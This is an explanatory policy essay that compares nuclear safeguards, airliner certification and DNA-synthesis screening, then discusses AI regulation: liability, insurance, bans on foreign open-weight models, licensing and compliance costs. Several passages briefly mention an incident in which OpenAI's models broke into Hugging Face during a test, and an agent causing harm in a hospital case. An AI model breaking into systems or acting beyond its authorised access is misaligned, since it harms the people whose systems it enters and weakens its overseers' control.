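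Safeguards can also be narrow by design, as in India, Israel and Pakistan, where they cover only specified items. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA concluded that those items had remained in peaceful use. This is consistent with all three countries having nuclear weapons, because they make them without using those items.

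Inspection only partly explains why most countries have not built nuclear weapons. Many never wanted a bomb, and others relied on American protection. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for their defence, to stop their weapons work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers members help with civilian nuclear power, and a country that cheats risks sanctions or an attack. Inspectors support this bargain by giving each government some evidence that its neighbours are complying.

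### Approving an aircraft

An airline cannot fly a new type of airliner until a regulator has approved the design, a step called type certification. The manufacturer must show through calculations, ground tests and test flights that the design meets detailed standards. For example, the aircraft must still be able to take off safely if one engine fails at the worst moment. The regulator also approves the factory and each finished aircraft. Airlines need an operating licence that covers maintenance and training, and their pilots must qualify on each type they fly.

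After a plane crash, independent investigators work out the cause. International rules limit the investigation to preventing future accidents and leave blame to the courts, so witnesses have less reason to keep quiet. The regulator can then order every airline to inspect or replace a faulty part.

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has calculated that commercial flights worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77, one for every 7.9 million in 2008–17, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. Regulation does not explain all of the decline, since engines became more reliable and simulators improved training. But regulators made many safety improvements compulsory, including devices that warn pilots of nearby mountains and other aircraft.

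Manufacturers and airlines also wanted safer flights for their own reasons. A crash kills their customers, makes headlines around the world and can ground a whole fleet.

### How certification failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

That interest did not prevent two crashes of the 737 MAX, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

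The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. During development Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful, but two Boeing pilots misled FAA officials about the change. Those officials, who were responsible for training requirements, then left MCAS out of their report on what pilots needed to know. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots had to train in a simulator.

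The FAA also reacted slowly. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, but the FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. Boeing later agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the agency.

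Delegation is hard to avoid. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. American regulators also delegated work throughout the decades in which flying became safer. The greater failure was that no independent reviewer re-examined MCAS after Boeing changed it. The MAX was an update of a design first approved in 1967, which made it easier to treat a dangerous change as minor.

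AI developers update their products far more often than Boeing does, so an AI regulator would face this problem constantly. A regulator that relies on the developer's tests needs enough expertise to repeat the important ones, and the developer must be firmly required to report changes. A second regulator also helps. Other countries had largely accepted the FAA's approval of the MAX, but European officials insisted on their own review before the plane returned to service.

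### How companies screen DNA orders

Biologists routinely order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Washington think tank IFP, reports that the materials for a poliovirus genome cost $300,000 in 2002 and now cost less than $1,000. IFP's researchers and their partners compared DNA with more than 200 other possible points for stopping a biological attack, such as laboratory equipment, and chose DNA because an order shows both what the customer wants and who the customer is.

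A supplier that screens its orders uses software to compare each one with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, a specialist decides whether the sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The supplier can refuse the order and tell the police.

Matching sequences to a list, like banning drugs by name, can miss something new that has the same effect. The alternative is to judge a sequence by what it would do. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes an American framework from 2024 that would have moved partly in this direction. Suppliers would first have checked for controlled pathogens and toxins, and from October 2026 also for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, wherever they came from.

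The phrase "known to contribute" still excludes dangers that nobody has studied. An expert comment published by the Science Media Centre describes predicting dangerous new proteins as a significant future challenge. False alarms are also a problem, because most people who order unfamiliar sequences are doing ordinary research.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested how well existing screening software detects proteins designed by AI. According to heise online's *Study*, they gave four commercial systems more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins, and thousands passed undetected. The team then worked with the software suppliers to repair the systems. After the repair, the systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec. The sequences existed only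 on computers, so nobody knows how many would have worked as real proteins.

It is encouraging that suppliers could install the repair without restricting the AI tools, but somebody had to find the problem first. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that rules based on lists may quickly become obsolete. They would instead judge screening software by testing what it can detect, and NIST, the American standards agency, has been developing such tests.

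### The rules in 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on synthetic DNA that takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers' identities, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the screening software, whereas the 2024 framework relied largely on companies' own assurances.

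The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. A new machine must run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. About three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funding, according to an estimate in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, so the policy covers most of the market. But a person planning an attack is unlikely to have federal funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, cites Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who thinks somebody could get around the 50-nucleotide minimum, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who points out that the rule for machines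 leaves out those already in use. NIST may also lack the money to do its part.

Two bipartisan bills in Congress would extend screening of synthetic DNA orders beyond federally funded buyers. The Senate bill, from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and require audits and simulated attacks, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

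Britain has had screening guidance since October 2024, but it is voluntary. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a law. Mehta and Hopkins describe a proposed EU law that would require all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU to carry out screening, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue. They do not expect the EU to adopt it before 2027. China has no national screening policy, although some of its largest suppliers screen voluntarily.

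### Suppliers that do not screen

About 200 companies make gene-length DNA. IFP puts 33% of them in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. Many American and European suppliers have screened for more than a decade, but others still don't. The guide describes ordering a short fragment of the Ebola genome and having it delivered to a shared office without being asked a single question.

Suppliers pay for screening, but everyone benefits from it. There is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and investigators would struggle to trace the DNA back to its maker, so a careless supplier has little to fear. The cost is small, though. In one study cited by IFP, checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI.

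IFP estimates that screening becomes a serious obstacle when about 80% of suppliers do it, whereas going from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing. It compares DNA screening to LoJack, a hidden tracker for stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. If 2% of cars have trackers, a thief who steals 100 cars has about an 87% chance of taking at least one with a tracker. But someone planning a biological attack may place only a few orders, so a much higher share of suppliers has to screen.

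Reporting refused orders and sharing records of them are as important as the screening software, because a refused buyer can otherwise try another supplier. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders and each of those catches 90% of the dangerous ones. A dangerous order sent to a random supplier then has a 28% chance of getting through. If the buyer can keep trying after a refusal, the chance that at least one order gets through rises to 73% after four attempts. If the first refusal leads to an arrest, the chance stays at 28%.

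IFP also wants to keep attackers from knowing which suppliers screen. The American policy works against this because researchers with federal grants have to know which suppliers are certified. But it also gives foreign suppliers a reason to screen. At least one German company bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American rules could affect roughly half the world's orders.

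Producers who already screen would like their competitors to bear the same cost. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter in which American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress to make screening compulsory. The AI companies also benefit if biological risk is controlled at the DNA supplier, because that removes some of the pressure to control it through their models. The proposal can still be right, and an independent cost-benefit study cited by IFP found that compulsory screening in Britain would save society £3.50 for every £1 spent.

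### The conditions for effective control

Three cases are too few to prove which conditions are essential, but they suggest why nuclear and aviation controls have been more effective than DNA screening.

| Condition | Nuclear material | Airliners | Synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Yes, plutonium and enriched uranium | Yes, specialised engines and parts | Partly, because long sequences are hard to make accurately |
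| Few suppliers | Yes | Yes, two companies build most large jets | About 200 for gene-length DNA |
| Hard to copy | Yes | Yes | No, laboratories copy DNA routinely |
| Easy to detect | Usually, though Iraq hid a programme | Yes | Mainly when somebody places an order |
| Producers' own interest in safety | Mixed, and strongest where a government fears its neighbours | Strong | Weak without a law |

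Training a frontier model meets several of these conditions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI supply chain with that for dual-use nuclear goods, which are equipment and materials with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, controls dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Training is also hard to hide. Belfield expected the largest run possible by 2030 to need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people.

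Belfield would use this concentration to recreate the nuclear bargain. An international agency would certify countries' AI rules, and only countries that passed could import advanced chips. But a country that can make its own chips has less to gain from the bargain, and smugglers have already moved many advanced chips into China. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if training methods became far more efficient or if developers could spread training across many sites. Efficiency has been improving quickly, while distributed training remains small in scale.

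A chip is also harder to safeguard than plutonium. It has many lawful uses, and an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre still doesn't know what they have computed. Developers have a weaker interest in safety than airlines do, because many of the people a model might harm are not the developer's customers. Frontier training still looks like a workable place for control, provided that the regulator has its own experts and doesn't depend on the developer as the FAA depended on Boeing.

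Almost none of these advantages apply to open-weight models once they are public. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, they could account for all of the nearly 400 aircraft in service, but no regulator could find every copy of Kimi K3. A regulator therefore has to make the right decision before a model is published.

Wrappers are an even worse fit because they need no scarce inputs, thousands of people can write them, and a private wrapper may leave no sign until somebody uses it. A licence for wrappers would mostly burden honest programmers. The exception is a company that sells a widely used wrapper, because it has a reputation to protect and can send every customer an update, much as a regulator can order a repair to every aircraft of one type.

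Agents fall in between, because many of them need something from outside the computer they run on. An agent can help someone plan a biological attack, but a supplier still has to provide the DNA, and can screen the order the same way whichever model was involved. The agent in the hospital case needed no physical supplies, so this kind of control would not have stopped it.

Aviation's system of accident investigation may transfer to AI agents more easily than its certification system. Airliners must carry recorders, and investigators can read them without the airline's permission. A similar rule could require companies that run agents to record what the agents do and give those records to an independent body after a serious accident. In the Hugging Face case, such a body could have started investigating as soon as OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models. The rule would not produce records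 from an agent that a criminal runs at home.

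## What each approach costs and whom it can reach

A regulator can give orders only to someone able to carry them out. Conduct rules often rely on damages, which a court can collect only from someone who has money, so these rules may have little effect on a small company that could do enormous harm.

### Defendants who cannot pay

Economists call a person or company "judgment proof" if a court could order them to pay more than they have. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person treats the accident as a $30,000 loss, because a court cannot collect the rest.

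Consider an AI developer with $10 million in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm:

Expected harm = 1% × $1 billion = $10 million

Expected payment = 1% × $10 million = $100,000

The developer bears only a hundredth of the risk it creates. Suppose better security would cost $1 million and halve the chance of disaster. It would prevent $5 million of expected harm but save the developer only $50,000, so a developer that cared only about money would not buy it. The same developer might also launch a product that earns $2 million, even though the expected harm is $10 million.

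Shavell finds that this problem weakens negligence law less than strict liability, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing under negligence. If a court accepted the better security as proper care, buying it would save the developer the whole $100,000. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when precautions require money rather than effort. In this example, neither rule would lead the developer to spend $1 million.

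Small companies that sell AI products are often in this position. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services run by young companies with little money, many of which also limit their liability in their terms of service. Their customers often chose AI because they could not afford a lawyer, so they probably cannot afford a lawsuit either.

The largest developers are much easier to sue. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors, and start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not survive it. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

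Trout nevertheless concludes that a lack of assets is not the main problem among frontier developers. They are racing for customers, and Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. If that is right, a developer that can pay damages may still take too little care.

Direct safety regulation avoids part of the problem, because a poor company must follow the same rules as a rich one before it can operate. But Shavell points out that the regulator must know which precautions to require. A company that obeys the rules also doesn't pay for the remaining risk, so it may still launch products whose expected harm exceeds their value.

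### Insurance and stricter liability

Compulsory insurance would make a company pay for its risk in advance. In the example, a fair premium for $1 billion of cover would be $10 million, which is everything the developer owns. The developer would not buy this policy voluntarily, because 99% of the premium would pay for losses it would not otherwise bear. If the law required the policy, the developer could continue only if investors thought the business was worth more than the harm it could be expected to cause, which is the right result in Shavell's model.

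An insurer that can check a developer's precautions will charge a careful developer less, which gives developers a financial reason to be careful. If the insurer can't check, a fully insured developer has no such reason and may take more risks than it would without insurance.

Although a minimum-assets rule is simpler, it excludes companies that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. A developer with $50 million could afford the $10 million premium but would fail a requirement to hold $1 billion. Shavell (2005) compares this kind of rule with compulsory insurance in more detail.

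Insurance against hacking is a discouraging precedent for insuring AI. According to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, companies kept many attacks secret, so insurers had little data. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details and based most premiums on a customer's revenue or industry, so customers saved little by improving their security. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do better with frequent, visible accidents, such as self-driving car crashes, and want mandatory incident reports to provide the missing data.

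Insurers have meanwhile been withdrawing from AI risks. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies by April 2026. Specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, so the largest would cover 5% of a $1 billion loss. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover.

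Larger losses could be insured the way the nuclear industry insures them. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes making frontier developers liable for catastrophes up to a limit, without proof of fault, and requiring them to insure that liability. Nobody else would be liable, which would simplify lawsuits but give companies that deploy the model less reason to be careful. CSIS proposes a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers. Somebody other than the developer would still bear any loss above the limit.

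In the 2025 article, Trout recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks only. A single specialist insurer, preferably owned by the developers, would have the expertise and the incentive to monitor them. The requirement would add a perimeter to a liability rule, and it would not help with the small developer in the example.

Strict liability makes it easier for victims to win, but a bankrupt defendant still cannot pay them. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* therefore adds punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to deter. They would have to apply to smaller accidents, while the company still had money to lose. In an abstract posted on LexBlog, Mark Geistfeld argues that strict liability would also make customers pay, through higher prices, for liability cover that often duplicates their own health insurance.

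### A foreign model that anyone can download

A foreign developer may be beyond the reach of American courts even if it has plenty of money. Days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. The administration's options would affect different people.

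| Measure | Whom it binds | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions or export restrictions on the developer | Americans who supply or do business with it | Download the weights |
| Procurement ban | Government agencies and their contractors | Use the model privately |
| Rule for hosting services | American download sites and cloud companies | Use a foreign site, or copy the model from someone else |
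| Ban on downloading or possession | Everyone in the country | Run the model secretly at home |

Z.ai's record shows how little trade restrictions do to stop downloads. The Commerce Department put the company, then known as Zhipu, on its Entity List in January 2025, and Z.ai later published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not listed more Chinese developers over distillation by mid-October 2026, although some people had expected it to. The government had relied instead on procurement bans, support for American open-weight models and developers' own defences against distillation.

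Procurement bans are the easiest measure to defend in court, because the government is choosing its own suppliers. NCUSCR's *U.S. Bars Foreign Access to New Anthropic Model* reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon expanded a list used to bar Chinese companies from its contracts, bringing the total to 188 entities, including Alibaba and Baidu. Alibaba develops the Qwen family of open-weight models.

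Such bans don't cover most private businesses. In a report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. It compared them to telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which small carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to spend billions of dollars to remove it. Finding every copy of a model would be harder, since a model can run inside another company's product under a different name.

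A wider ban would face limits in export law and in the president's emergency economic powers. Congress exempted "informational materials" from those powers in 1988 and broadened the exemption in 1994 to cover any format, but it is unsettled whether the exemption protects model weights. Even the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of the most advanced closed models, exempted open-weight ones, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes.

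Congress could pass a new law that the exemption would not limit. S. 321, a bill introduced in 2025, would have prohibited imports of AI technology developed in China. Any such law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. In 2000, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Judges might treat model weights differently, since people can't read billions of numbers the way they read code.

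The best precedent for a hosting rule is the 2024 TikTok law, which barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, largely because China might use the app to collect Americans' data. A model running on an American company's own computers does not have to send any data to China, so the government would need a different justification, such as the model's ability to hack.

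A hosting rule would mostly affect people who obey the law, including defenders. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (Provos, 2026) gives an example. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company tried to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 events from the attack, but commercial frontier services blocked the work. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours.

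Large technology companies also oppose broad restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter in July 2026 defending access to open-weight models, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Nvidia benefits when more companies run their own models, because those companies need chips. Anthropic, which sells a closed model, didn't sign. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a blanket ban and preferred controls based on a model's capability and the risk of misuse. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, used the slogan "Regulate conduct, not code".

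### Whether licences protect the leading companies

Howard (2023) made an early version of the argument against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, published that July, days after Anderljung and colleagues published their proposal for frontier regulation. Howard starts by distinguishing having a model's weights from using the model through a restricted service. A person with the weights can study the model, retrain it and remove its limits. If only a few licensed companies may hold the weights of the best models, they gain an advantage over everyone else, including the governments that regulate them.

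Howard expects this advantage to grow, because companies can use good models to build better ones. A licence would add another barrier for newcomers and give a small, unelected board control over who can build the most powerful technology. Ambitious people would then try to gain influence over the board. Howard would regulate high-risk uses instead and require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

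Howard also argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for this argument because the harm occurred during development. Read strictly, the claim may still be true, since OpenAI was using its models in a test.

The more recent dispute concerns a proposal Anthropic (2026) published in June. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would publish a risk report every six months, let independent evaluators examine their models, and face fines that rise with their revenue. Anthropic also lists ways a government could block dangerous models but does not commit to one.

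Provos calls this a "competitive moat". Anthropic already pays for lawyers, safety teams and evaluators, so a law requiring them would add less to its costs than to a rival's. Provos finds the exemption for small companies inadequate because a challenger would lose it just as it became a serious competitor. The spending test could also cover a company that has no revenue yet. Provos suspects that the rules would protect high prices. In July 2026, Z.ai charged $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5.

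The exemption is a better answer than Provos allows. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford evaluators, and the rules would bind Anthropic too. A rule can also be useful even if it would benefit the company proposing it. But Anthropic says it may make sense to add a threshold based on capability as training gets cheaper. If that threshold replaced the financial tests, small companies could lose their protection.

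Howard and Provos both argue that a licence would be ineffective, because capabilities spread anyway, and that it would concentrate power. These claims are in tension, since a licensed company gains little power if everyone else can download an equally good model. Both can be true only if law-abiding customers avoid unlicensed models and criminals don't. Banks and hospitals plausibly would avoid them, so a licence could raise the prices they pay while doing little to limit attackers.

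Open-weight developers of any size would have more trouble complying than closed ones because they cannot monitor users or recall a model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) criticizes compute thresholds for creating a "regulatory cliff", above which an open developer may be liable for whatever strangers do with its model. Yet the article accepts that frontier developers might have to get an outside evaluation before release, share the results with the government and explain their decision. It therefore disagrees with Anthropic mostly about the power to refuse a release.

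Private evaluators could protect incumbents as well. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Stout, 2026) compares them to the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests paying evaluators from a common fund, rating their work and assigning the best ones to developers at random. Random assignment would weaken the incentive to please a customer, but a country with only a few qualified evaluators would still depend on people who know the developers well.

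### Officials' power to favour or punish

An official who can stop a model's release can also threaten to stop it in order to win other concessions. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) imagines an administration that first asks for protection against cyberweapons and later asks why a model disagrees with federal policy.

Loesel's example is China, which in 2022 began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. In 2023 it added security assessments for public generative AI services. Regulators then began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics as well as its safety, which turned registration into licensing. The same change is less likely in the United States, where courts and elections limit officials more than China's system does, but it could happen without a new law.

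The Center for American Progress warns that a president could use a secret system to play favourites, for example by giving one political party's national committee early access to a model and denying it to the other, or by clearing a company in which the president's family had invested while blocking its competitor. These examples are hypothetical, but the administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February 2026 when it restricted the company's models that June. Security concerns may still fully explain the restriction.

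Anthropic's proposal includes several possible safeguards. The agency would have to ask a court to impose a penalty or restriction. In an emergency, it could perhaps issue a temporary order itself, but the order would lapse unless a court upheld it. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an independent finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own opinion of a model. It would hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could get a fast court hearing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the system to the FAA's control of aircraft and asks for protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress would also let Congress overrule a restriction.

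Each safeguard has a weakness. An agency that can act only on an evaluator's finding can do nothing about a danger the evaluator missed. Published criteria make favouritism easier to spot, but developers could train their models to pass published tests. A regulator could avoid this by publishing the standard and procedure but keeping the test questions secret.

Judicial review may achieve little when the government cites national security. Cremean (2025) finds that American courts uphold agencies' decisions on exports, and the 2018 export-control law exempts those decisions from the usual procedure for challenging an agency. Judges would need a clear legal standard and access to the secret evidence before they could do much more than defer.

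A time limit also protects a developer less than it seems to, because a court that later lifts the order cannot restore the lead the developer lost during the delay.

Officials would have this discretion even without a licensing law, since the administration restricted models in June 2026 under export law. Conduct rules also involve discretion, because prosecutors choose whom to charge. But a prosecutor must usually prove the case before the defendant is punished, whereas a company waiting for permission loses money while officials decide.

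### What compliance costs

Conduct and infrastructure rules impose costs on far more people than a frontier licence does. Checks on cloud computing affect every customer and also create privacy problems. Rules on use can require a small employer or clinic to assess software it did not build and cannot inspect.

Uncertainty adds to the cost of a liability rule. A business knows that it must not commit fraud, but it may not know what counts as reasonable care when an AI agent handles its customers' money. If its insurer also excludes AI, one lawsuit could ruin it. CSIS argues that many businesses will treat an activity they cannot insure as if it were illegal. A liability rule that seems lenient could therefore discourage small companies from using AI at all, while large ones cover their own losses.

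Estimates of these costs are poor. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation predicted that the EU's AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a smaller business might pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. Researchers at CEPS, who had worked on the cost study behind those numbers, replied that the Center had misused their figures. The original figures assumed a company that was not already doing any of the required work, and most AI systems would not count as high-risk. Both sides were discussing a draft that legislators later changed. The high-risk rules have still not started, so the estimates cannot yet be checked against actual costs.

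The figure for infrastructure rules is newer but measures lost orders instead. SemiAnalysis puts these at $12.58 billion for the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. Some of those orders may return or be replaced by other customers' orders, and the estimate excludes what data centres spend on checking who their customers are.

There is even less evidence about what frontier rules would cost. Provos says that compliance would burden challengers but gives no figure, and Anthropic describes the duties without estimating their cost. As a rough illustration, suppose a company just above Anthropic's spending threshold hired 50 people for this work at $400,000 each. That would cost $20 million a year, or 2% of its $1 billion research budget. A company could absorb that expense much more easily than a delay of several months to its main product, so the cost of a frontier rule probably depends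 more on whether the company has to wait for permission than on how many reports it has to write.

Developers covered by California's SB 53 have had to comply since January 2026, so they should know what compliance has cost them. A legislature could ask them for the figures, though companies would have a reason to overstate their costs if they oppose the law or understate them if they support it.
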